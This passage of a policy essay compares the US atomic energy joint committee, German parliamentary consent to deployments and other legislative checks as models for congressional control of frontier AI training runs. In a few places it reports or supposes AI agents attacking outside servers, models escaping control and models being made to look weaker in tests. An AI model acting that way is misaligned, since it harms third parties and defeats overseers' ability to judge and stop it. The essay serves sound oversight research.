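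By the early 1970s, groups worried about reactor safety were arguing that the AEC could not properly regulate an industry it existed to promote. Some of the committee's members had begun to agree, and others wanted the committee to cover energy in general. In 1974 Congress replaced the AEC, on which the committee had built its influence, with two agencies, one to regulate nuclear power and one to develop energy technology.

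Other committees wanted the joint committee's jurisdiction. The House Appropriations Committee had long regarded it as an "irresponsible newcomer", and in October 1974 the House told its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear energy, including waste. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Holifield and several other leading members had retired by the end of that year. In January 1977 House Democrats took away the joint committee's power over bills, and on 5 August both chambers voted to abolish it.

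### The 9/11 Commission's proposal

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It suggested that Congress create either a joint intelligence committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber that would both write intelligence policy and control the intelligence budget.

Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* quoted a commission spokesman who praised the old committee's prestige and power. A senior Republican Senate aide told the newspaper that a joint committee would weaken oversight and "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee". The few remaining joint committees, such as the Joint Economic Committee, had almost no part in writing laws.

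The Congressional Research Service doubted that Congress could recreate the committee by copying its legal powers. The committee had been fairly passive for its first three years and grew powerful later through strong personalities and favourable circumstances. Most members of Congress had known little about atomic energy and deferred to it, whereas many had firm views on intelligence. The Supreme Court had ended the legislative veto, although the Research Service suggested that instructions in spending reports might partly replace it. Nobody knew how such a committee would work if different parties controlled the House and the Senate.

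The study also pointed out that both intelligence committees had held the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s without gaining similar influence. This is good evidence that the right alone gives a committee little influence, and that the atomic committee's power came mainly from an agency's need for its support.

Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have required Congress to adopt one of the commission's two models before it adjourned. The Senate instead passed a narrower reorganisation on 9 October 2004, which ended the eight-year limit for members of its Intelligence Committee. Neither chamber's intelligence reform bill included a joint committee, probably largely because of committee politics. A joint committee would have taken work from existing committees, and Roll Call noted that both chambers had spent decades taking back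 authority from joint bodies.

### Proposals for an AI committee

Congress has so far given AI only a temporary bipartisan body. Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* describes a group of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans that House leaders chose to study the subject. Its co-chair, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, then wanted a select committee, according to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time and without power over bills. In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee in the Senate to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

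The idea gained attention after Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. According to Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026), the Colorado senator had already compared the regulation frontier models need with the rules for nuclear weapons and aircraft. On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and asked for a plan to regulate AI. He suggested a select committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with the technology. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the letter as part of a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how best to set limits on AI quickly.

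*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee. He also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former technical advisory body. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, supports a joint select committee because of the danger from AI systems that do AI research.

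| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Van Hollen's joint committee | Hickenlooper's select committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chambers | Both | Both | Senate |
| Main work | Writing laws and shaping an agency's decisions | Developing bipartisan bills with expert advice | Helping the Senate keep pace and drawing attention to AI |
| Other committees | Lost nearly all their power over atomic energy | Keep oversight of AI | Continue their work |

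Both senators would add a committee to those that already deal with AI, whereas the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy replaced its rivals. This makes their proposals easier to pass but the new committee weaker. An agency or developer could still play one committee off against another, and neither proposal includes a waiting period before a training run.

An AI committee would need a statute to have rights to information similar to the atomic committee's. The Senate can set up a select committee by itself, and the two chambers can create a joint committee by a resolution that does not go to the president. But a resolution cannot order a company or an agency to report its plans. The atomic committee could insist on information partly because a statute gave it the right to do so.

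Secrecy would also be disputed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023, and want the next leader to work in public. The atomic committee's history supports them on general policy, since its private dealings with the AEC kept many decisions out of public debate. Their argument is weaker when the subject is training methods or security flaws. The 1957 fallout hearings suggest a sensible division, with the committee discussing the risks to the public openly while weapon designs stayed secret.

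### Features that depended on the government's monopoly

Under the 1946 Act the government owned all the country's bomb factories and bomb material, and hired private companies as contractors. Each step in the programme therefore needed an official decision and public money, which gave the committee many chances to intervene. Private AI developers make most of the equivalent decisions themselves.

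| Feature of the atomic committee | Would it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| Expert staff with security clearance | Yes, if Congress pays enough to recruit them |
| Limit on the majority party's seats | Yes |
| Sole power over bills on the subject | Possible under the chambers' rules, but many committees would lose work |
| Right to full information | Yes for agencies; developers would need a new legal duty with penalties |
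| Waiting periods | Only for government training runs, or for private ones that need a licence |
| Influence through budgets and nominees | Only over agencies |
| Near-monopoly of secrets within Congress | Mostly no, because developers hold the secrets and can brief any member |

The period after 1954, when private companies ran reactors under federal licences, is a closer precedent for AI than the early weapons programme. Even then, the government had more control than it has today over AI developers, who buy their chips from other companies. The government owned the reactors' enriched fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, so a company could not run a reactor without its cooperation.

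Members of Congress are also less likely to leave AI to 18 colleagues than their predecessors were to leave atomic energy to the Joint Committee. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and AI affects the work of nearly every committee. An AI committee would therefore lose more votes on the floor than the atomic committee did. It would also have more trouble shielding an industry from critics, a difficulty that would have been an advantage in the 1960s.

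Congress could give an AI committee a different mission. The 1946 Act told the atomic committee to study the "development, use, and control" of atomic energy, and its members cared most about development. A new law could limit the AI committee to safety and leave support for the industry to the commerce committees. Hickenlooper suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors, and Van Hollen wants to prohibit forms of it that could let AI agents escape human control. A committee shaped by their proposals would start out more interested in restraint than McMahon's did. Its later members might not share that interest, especially if the committee attracted legislators from states with large data centres. The atomic committee attracted members from New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington, where the government had its main nuclear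 sites.

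## Parliaments whose consent is binding

The US Constitution bars committee vetoes, but other democracies let a legislature, and sometimes a single committee, block an executive decision, most often over the use of troops. Brummer's *Die begrenzten „war powers“ des Bundestags* (2014) cites a comparison of 49 democracies by Dirk Peters and Wolfgang Wagner, which found that about a third of the parliaments could veto a military deployment in advance. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, ranks in the top group.

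### Consent to send troops abroad

In 1993 the German government sent soldiers to operations in Bosnia and Somalia on its own authority. The opposition Social Democrats challenged this in court, as did the Free Democrats, who were part of the government. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994) allowed such missions but required the Bundestag's "constitutive" approval, which means the government normally has no authority to start a mission until parliament has voted for it. The judges derived this rule from the constitution's defence provisions as a whole, not from any single article, and left the details to legislation.

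The Bundestag settled those details in the Parliamentary Participation Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, 2005). The government must submit a motion that states the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, duration and cost, along with the capabilities of the forces and the maximum number of soldiers. Members can accept or reject the motion but cannot amend it, and they can withdraw their consent later.

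A consent law for frontier training runs could copy this list, with a ceiling on operations in place of the ceiling on soldiers. If the first vote covered 10^26 operations, the developer would need a second vote to go further, and by then members could see test results from the partly trained model. The German Act requires no consent for planning and preparation, a gap that would matter more for AI because a developer that has bought its chips and built its data centre has spent most of the money before the run begins. Members would then find it harder to refuse.

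Minor missions can go ahead without a vote. The government explains why the mission is minor, and the Bundestag's president sends the motion to the leaders of the parliamentary groups, to senior members of the foreign affairs and defence committees, and to every other member. Consent counts as given unless one parliamentary group, or 5 per cent of all members, demands a full decision within seven days. In today's Bundestag of 630 seats, 5 per cent means 32 members. A small opposition party can therefore force a vote, though it will probably lose.

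The government can start a mission before the Bundestag consents if delay would be dangerous, or to rescue people whose lives a public debate would put at risk. It must then ask for consent as soon as possible, and must end the mission if the Bundestag refuses.

In February 2011 German soldiers evacuated German citizens from the Libyan town of Nafurah in a single day. The Federal Constitutional Court's *On the scope of the requirement of parliamentary approval for deployments* (2015) classed this as an armed deployment that needed consent, but accepted that it was over before the Bundestag could vote. A vote afterwards would have had no legal effect, so the government only had to report to parliament promptly, normally in writing. The court also insisted on deciding for itself whether the danger had been imminent.

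An emergency exception would work badly for AI if a developer could finish a whole training run under it. If parliament later refuses consent, soldiers can be withdrawn, but a finished model would still exist. Even a run that stops halfway leaves a partly trained model on the developer's computers, so the law would have to specify whether the developer may keep, use or sell it.

### A ruling five years late

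Early in 2003, as war in Iraq approached, German soldiers helped crew NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey. The government called the flights routine and did not ask for parliament's consent. On 20 March the opposition Free Democrats proposed that the Bundestag demand a vote on the mission, but the majority rejected it. Five days later the Constitutional Court refused to issue an interim order, and the flights ended on 17 April.

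The Free Democrats eventually won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Deployment of German soldiers in AWACS aircraft over Turkey required the approval* (2008) held that the government should have sought parliament's approval because it had concrete reasons to expect fighting. The judges added that the rule must favour parliament in doubtful cases, and described parliamentary consent as "part of the structural principle of the separation of powers".

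The case also shows that parliamentary consent is easier to enforce in Germany than in the United States. A parliamentary group can defend the Bundestag's rights in court even if most members would rather not, whereas the members of Congress who sued over Contra aid lacked standing. But the German ruling came five years after the mission, which lasted seven weeks. The 116-day training run in the opening example would also end long before a final judgment, so a consent rule for AI would depend on whether judges were willing to issue interim orders.

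### 188 motions

The Bundestag's *Bundeswehreinsatz im Ausland im BT* (2018) counts 188 government motions on deployments between the 1994 ruling and July 2018. Members adopted 187 and rejected none; the other went to the committees and never came to a final vote. About 138 of the motions asked to extend an existing mission. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), counts slightly differently and reports 167 extensions by 27 May 2021.

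Urgent motions took only a few days, according to *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (2013), a study by the Berlin think tank SWP. For the mission against the Islamic State, the government decided on 1 December 2015 and the Bundestag consented on 4 December (Federal Constitutional Court 2019). The plenary debate on 2 December lasted 77 minutes, and AICGS's *A New Assertiveness?* (2015) calls it "heated, and personal". The Greens complained that the mission lacked a plausible strategy and needed more discussion.

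Extensions attract less attention. The Bundestag first approved a naval mission off Lebanon in 2006. *Letztmalige Verlängerung des Bundeswehreinsatzes im Libanon* (Hausding, 2026) announced a 30-minute debate for 25 June 2026 on the government's request to extend the mission for the last time. The Bundestag had never refused an extension in two decades, and the mission is closing because the UN Security Council decided to end it.

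Brummer used the original Lebanon decision to examine why the Bundestag's veto has so little effect. The governing coalition held more than 72 per cent of the seats in 2006, so its members could have pressed for changes without much risk of defeating the mission, but he found them reluctant to oppose their own government. The opposition parties were more willing but lacked the votes and disagreed with one another. Specialists on defence and foreign policy knew enough to challenge the government's plans, but they were divided in the same way.

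The government also has an advantage because only it can propose a mission, and by then it has often made promises to allies. Even a mission to defend a NATO member needs the Bundestag's consent, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025) concludes that the Bundestag would have little political room to refuse. A government that had agreed to train a model jointly with its allies could likewise argue that its parliament had little room to refuse.

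A chancellor can also make it harder for parliament to refuse. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on German forces for the campaign against terrorism, including in Afghanistan, with a vote of confidence in his government. He received 336 votes, two more than he needed. The legal commentary *Quo vadis democratic control* argues that this destroyed the deployment's broad support and prevented a serious debate. Opposition members who favoured the mission could not vote for it without also supporting Schröder.

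A parliament with a real veto can stop something that its government and a powerful ally both want, as Turkey's did in 2003. On 1 March, it voted on whether to let about 62,000 US troops use the country to invade Iraq from the north. The vote was 264 in favour and 250 against, with 19 abstentions. The motion needed a majority of the members present, or 267, so it failed by three votes. The governing party held about two thirds of the seats and its leaders supported the motion, but they had not required their members to vote for it. The United States had to change its invasion plan.

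### Changes made before a vote

Germany's voting record leaves out proposals that the government changed or dropped because it expected to lose. Brummer describes how this could happen. Senior members of the governing parties meet ministers over breakfast, raise objections in their parliamentary groups and take part in coalition talks before the cabinet settles its motion. Governments sometimes inform members early to find out whether a position could win a majority. *Peaceful legislatures?*, a study of Germany and Italy, concludes that parliaments affect whether a country deploys its forces and how it uses them.

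This influence is real but hard to measure, because a minister who drops a plan after such a conversation has no reason to announce it. It also belongs mainly to the governing parties, since an opposition member may learn the terms of a mission only when the motion arrives, too late to change them.

The Bundestag has at least kept its formal power. A commission recommended in 2015 that it retain the consent rule and define deployments more precisely, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. In January 2016 the two governing groups introduced a bill that was based on this advice and would also have strengthened members' rights to information. The Christian Democrats then withdrew their support.

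### Committees that decide alone

Military deployments normally need a vote of the whole chamber. The legal study *Das Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* finds that the Bundestag could delegate this power to a committee only within limits. For some other decisions, European parliaments rely on a committee. The table compares three such committees with a British one that has no power to refuse.

| Committee | Basis of its power | If its members object |
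|---|---|---|
| Bundestag budget committee, on large defence contracts | A committee resolution of 1981 and later budget practice | The ministry does not sign |
| Bundestag confidential panel, on intelligence budgets | Section 10a of the Federal Budget Code | The services cannot use the money |
| Danish European Affairs Committee, on EU negotiations | An understanding with the government from 1973 | The minister has to change position |
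| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Justice and Security Act 2013 | The government can go ahead |

The German defence ministry must get the budget committee's approval before signing any contract worth more than 25 million euros. The threshold has barely changed since it was first set at 50 million marks, so decades of inflation have brought many more contracts above it. The committee now considers around a hundred a year. Its power resembles the one Congress's Appropriations Committees kept over NASA, because the ministry also needs the committee for its next budget.

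Formal rejections are rare, since a contract without enough support usually disappears from the agenda. In June 2017 the ministry wanted to lease Israeli Heron TP drones that could carry weapons. The Social Democrats, the junior partner in the coalition, refused to support the contract, so the ministry could not sign it. A year later the committee approved a lease without the weapons. It did not approve the purchase of missiles for the drones until April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed the Social Democrats' position.

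This is much better evidence of anticipated refusal than the deployment votes. The committee delayed the armed version by almost five years, and the ministry changed its proposal to get the drones at all. The decisive objection came from a coalition partner rather than the opposition, and the chancellor's party could not replace that partner's votes.

The confidential panel handles spending that is too secret for the full budget committee. The Bundestag elects the panel from among the committee's members, and the panel examines the intelligence services' detailed budgets and reports only the totals. Its deliberations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it cuts or refuses a request.

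Small panels can exclude inconvenient members. In the 1980s the Bundestag gave approval of the intelligence agencies' budgets to five members, none of them from the Greens, who sued. The Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement in 1986, with two judges dissenting. But in 2012 it rejected most of a plan to let nine members make urgent or confidential decisions about the euro rescue fund. The judges held that every member of the Bundestag shares responsibility for the budget, and allowed the panel to decide alone only on bond purchases that had to remain secret. A German committee that ruled on all training runs in private would probably meet the same objection, though one that handled only the secret parts of a decision would have a better chance of being upheld.

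Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, controls ministers before they negotiate in Brussels. On important matters, a minister presents a negotiating position to the European Affairs Committee, which has 17 members. The chair then checks whether the parties that object hold a majority in the Folketing:

179 seats ÷ 2 = 89.5, so parties with 90 seats can refuse a mandate

The minister gets a mandate unless a majority opposes it. Outright refusals are rare, partly because ministers can amend their position during the meeting. The system has more effect than Germany's deployment votes because Denmark has had minority governments most of the time since 1973. A Danish minister often has to win over a party outside the government, which can ask for something in return. No court enforces the mandate, but a majority that felt betrayed could vote the minister out of office.

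### Access without a veto

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. It can examine the spending, policies and administration of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the country's main intelligence agencies, and some of their past operations. It can examine other security work only if the prime minister agrees. It cannot stop an operation or withhold money.

The government also has considerable control over the committee. The prime minister nominates its members, although Parliament appoints them. The prime minister can also remove sensitive material from the committee's reports after consulting it, and ministers can withhold some information. In 2018 the committee ended its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officers involved. It sent a report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October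 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

The committee can still embarrass a government, as it did with the Russia report. It is stronger than the Gang of Eight in one respect, because it has its own staff and writes reports. But an AI committee built on this model would mostly explain bad decisions after they were made.

### How far these powers reach into AI

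Most frontier training runs take place in the United States and China, where the Bundestag and the Folketing have no authority. Europe has some developers, such as Mistral in Paris, but a German consent rule would not cover a run in France or stop a German company from renting chips abroad.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already regulates the resulting models, but it does not require developers to get permission to train them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and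 to restrict a model's availability in the EU market or withdraw it.

A member state's law requiring parliamentary consent for private training could conflict with the EU AI Act. According to its preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the Act allows them to. The passage refers to systems, not models, so a court might leave some room for national rules, but a drafter could not count on that.

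National parliaments have a freer hand over military AI, which the Act exempts. Suppose the German defence ministry rented the 25,000 chips in the opening example for 116 days, at an assumed price of 2 euros per chip per hour:

25,000 × 116 × 24 × €2 = about €139 million

That is more than five times the threshold for defence contracts, so the budget committee could refuse to approve the training run. If the foreign intelligence service trained the model, the cost would appear in the secret budget that the confidential panel approves. But in both cases the members would be judging a purchase, and neither procedure requires a safety report. A ministry that trained a model on computers it already owned might not need a new contract.

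A parliament's binding consent could also cover training on civilian supercomputers. JUPITER, a publicly funded machine in western Germany, has about 24,000 advanced chips. If one project could use all of them at 40 per cent of their full speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 120 days. German budget law lets the Bundestag lock money until it consents to the spending, and in practice the budget committee usually makes that decision. The Bundestag could therefore make federal money for such a run depend on the committee's approval, which Congress could not do. The lock would cover only the federal share of the cost, since the EU and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia also pay for JUPITER.

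The European Parliament has a veto much closer to the one that the US Supreme Court struck down. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that the EU's legislators allow the Commission to write. Either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change on its own within three months, and can extend that period by another three. To block it, the Parliament needs the votes of a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720.

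In September 2016 the European Parliament used its veto to reject the Commission's rules on information sheets for small investors, by 602 votes to 4. The Commission revised the rules, and the EU postponed the start of the scheme by a year. Members could vote so heavily against the Commission partly because the Commission does not depend on a fixed governing majority in the Parliament. The Parliament could also veto an attempt by the Commission to raise the AI Act's threshold and exempt more models. But it could not use the veto to block a particular training run, because the Act does not let the Commission decide whether a run may begin.

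## Whether a legislature can decide in time

The European Parliament has three months to object when the Commission changes the AI Act's compute threshold. A developer with enough chips can complete a frontier training run in less time. How much this matters depends on what the legislature wants to decide.

A legislative committee could decide whether a training run may start. If the law forbids runs without permission, members can take as long as they need while the developer waits. The committee could also review a run that is under way, but members would have to act before the run finishes. Or it could order an emergency stop, for example when a model breaks out of a test and attacks another company's computers. Someone has to stop the model within hours or minutes, which is too little time for a vote.

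### The length of a run

The formula for the size of a run also gives its length. For 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40 per cent of full speed:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A million such chips would need about three days.

| Size of run | 25,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
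| 10^25 operations | 12 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 operations | 116 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 3.2 years | 289 days | 29 days |

These figures assume that the developer uses every chip for one job and loses no time to breakdowns. They also assume a chip speed of roughly that of an Nvidia H200 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Newer chips are faster, and less precise arithmetic can speed training up further. But developers need many of their chips to serve customers, so few developers could use a million chips for a single run.

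Training times will probably shrink. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. If one developer's cluster grew at that rate, the 29-day run would take 12 days a year later and less than five the year after. Developers may choose larger runs, which would offset some of the reduction.

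If a law gave Congress 30 days to respond but let training begin on the day of the notice, the run on 100,000 chips would finish a day before the deadline, and the run on a million chips would finish 27 days before it. The law therefore has to delay the start of training, as existing laws delay arms sales. Congress then gets its 30 days however short the run is, but the wait doubles the length of the slower project and makes the faster one about 11 times as long.

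A developer can avoid most of this delay by giving notice while it is still preparing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that a great deal of planning and internal checking comes before a frontier run. He suggests that regulators could eventually approve runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the chips did stand idle, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the wait would cost:

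100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $2 = $144 million

For a million chips it would cost ten times as much. Both figures are upper limits because the developer could use the chips for other work in the meantime.

### Reviewing a run that has started

A developer with 100,000 chips takes two weeks to get halfway through a training run of 10^26 operations, which is enough time for a committee to hold a classified briefing and perhaps a hearing. With a million chips, it takes a day and a half, which is barely enough time for committee staff to read the test results.

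The law can create more time by requiring the developer to pause training at set points. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can stop and resume without losing much work. During each pause, technical officials could examine the model while the committee's staff followed their findings. Training would resume once the model met conditions Congress had written beforehand.

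Outside evaluators could help a committee decide in time if they already had access to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving such evaluators continuing access like that of employees. But METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. A committee that relied on evaluators would need a legal right to the unredacted version to check their conclusions.

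### What counts as a run

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. They can repeat the second stage many times on the same pretrained model, so training may not have the clear beginning and end that a law regulating "a run" assumes.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A committee that approved only the pretraining would not have examined what caused those gains. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement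 learning, which carries its own safety risks.

Counting all the computation behind a model closes part of this gap but leaves out the research that made the model possible. Developers try new methods in many smaller experiments, none of which has to come near a threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in the computation Anthropic uses for research explains much of its recent speed, and that this supports regulating research computing. By the time a large run reached a committee, the developer would already have made most of the discoveries behind it.

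### Kaplan's figures and the 10^26 threshold

Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That total covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post.

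A committee with power over runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have had no authority over most of the year's Claude models. A commenter replying to backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more, so the threshold might still have covered those. But the same commenter estimates that methods new in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third. If so, a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations before those methods would now need about 10^26, and one more improvement would take it below the threshold.

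Belfield anticipated this weakness in 2024. His proposals depended on progress continuing to come largely from more computing power, and he wrote that significant improvements in algorithms would greatly weaken the case for the proposals.

One remedy is to lower the training-compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the 10^26 FLOPs threshold did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside servers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

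David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers and help richer laboratories. He puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Congress could meet much of his objection by exempting companies below a certain size. The speed of such runs is harder to deal with. A million chips can perform 10^25 operations in seven hours, so a committee could only act before or after the run.

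### Other triggers

A law could instead apply when a model reaches a certain level of ability in tests, when a company spends a certain amount, or when it controls a certain amount of computing power. The choice of threshold affects how many decisions legislators would face. The estimates below cover only the five US developers that lead the field.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. More recent evidence suggests that smaller runs happen more often. Anthropic's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Three models in four months equals nine a year, although some may share a pretrained model.

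In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a rule that required a review for every $10 billion spent would apply to Anthropic about four times a year.

| Trigger | Assumption for five developers | Decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each run above 10^26 operations | One or two runs each | 5–10 |
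| Each run above 10^25 operations | Nine models each | About 45 |
| Tested capability | Each passes two new danger levels a year | About 10 |
| Spending | A review per $10 billion, at Anthropic's current rate | About 20 |
| Total compute | An annual licence for each company | 5 |

These numbers are rough, but they are small enough for any committee to handle. Eilberg's subcommittee reviewed 340 deportation cases before it picked out Chadha's. Floor votes are scarcer, and if each training run above 10^25 operations needed a joint resolution of approval, Congress would have to pass more than one for every week it normally sits.

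Spending is the easiest of these to audit but the worst guide to danger. It includes the cost of serving customers, so a company with a popular product would face more reviews than a more secretive one that spent less and trained riskier models. Prices also change. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, the same rule would lead to 16 reviews of it alone next year.

Tested capability is closest to what legislators care about. Because the test has to come before the training run, a law could apply it to the developer's previous model. If that model exceeded a dangerous level of skill in hacking, for example, the developer would need permission for its next run, whatever the size of that run. The developer would have a reason to make its model look weaker than it is, so outsiders would have to run the tests.

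A rule on total compute does not need to define a training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, in hours of chip time, and record what each job was for. In their example, restrictions cut the share of a company's computing spent on research to make models more capable from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

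A formula that Tadepalli uses gives an idea of the effect. In it, progress in software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. If labour and total computing stay the same:

(20 ÷ 66)^0.45 = 0.58

Cutting research computing by 70 per cent would thus slow progress by about 42 per cent. The exponents are uncertain, so this is only a rough estimate.

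An annual licence based on total compute looks like the best main trigger for a legislature. Members would have few decisions to make, on a predictable date, and developers could not change the total by dividing up their training. A capability test could bring a case back early if a model proved more dangerous than expected. But members would approve a company's plans in general and might never examine the particular run that caused harm.

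Another option is to regulate the use of a finished model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law that would include a wait before a new frontier model could help build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait itself, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. That is two or three times the usual period for an arms sale, and it would begin once there was a model to test. Congress could use that time, but the wait would come too late to prevent the model's training or theft.

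### How fast Congress acts

Congress can pass a law within days when its leaders agree. On 14 September 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks, the Senate authorised the use of military force by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. President Bush signed the resolution on 18 September.

The bank rescue of 2008 took 13 days to become law. The Treasury sent Congress its request for $700 billion on 20 September, and the House rejected the bill by 228 to 205 on 29 September. Share prices fell sharply that day. The Senate passed a revised version on 1 October, the House then approved it, and it became law on 3 October.

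In March 2020 the Senate passed a pandemic relief act of about $2 trillion by 96 to 0, six days after its introduction. Representative Thomas Massie wanted a recorded vote in the House, so its leaders called members back to Washington to ensure a quorum. The House approved the act by voice vote on 27 March, and President Trump signed it the same day.

Congress passed each of these laws quickly enough to fit within a 30-day waiting period. But each gave the executive money or powers that the president wanted, so Congress did not need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Members could also see the emergency for themselves, which they could not do with a training run that might produce a dangerous model. In their haste, members set no end date for the 2001 authorisation, and later presidents relied on it for military action in countries that members had not discussed.

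Congress's response to AI in 2026 was much slower. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. By 4 September, several members had asked for hearings and 20 representatives had signed a letter to the speaker, but Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found no committee preparing one. A congressional aide told her that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void." The Senate was away until 14 September, and House leaders had just cancelled two weeks of sessions so that members could campaign. The Senate had about eight weeks of sessions left in the year, and the House had about six.

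A developer with 100,000 chips could have started a training run of 10^26 operations on 14 August and finished it on 12 September, before the Senate returned. Leaders can recall members from a recess, but they are unlikely to do so for one company's training plans. A waiting period that counts only days of session, as the law on nuclear cooperation does, would protect Congress's time to decide, but the length of a developer's wait would then depend on the congressional calendar.

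Recess contributed to the delay, but Congress was slow mainly because its members disagreed, and a shorter procedure would not change that. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that senators still had no agreement on what to do when they came back. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Meanwhile, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If a bill takes a year to pass, about twice as much now changes in that time.

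### Quick to stop, slow to start

Because Congress cannot react within hours, it could let one or two people stop a training run at once, but require more time and more people's agreement to start or resume one. Similarly, a nuclear reactor operator can shut the reactor down immediately, but the station has to review an unexpected shutdown before restarting. Germany's emergency exception for troops does the opposite, because it lets a deployment start quickly.

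The argument for the rule is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If officials stop a safe run, the developer loses time and can resume from a saved copy. If they allow a dangerous one, the model may escape or spread before anyone can recall it. A stop is worthwhile when:

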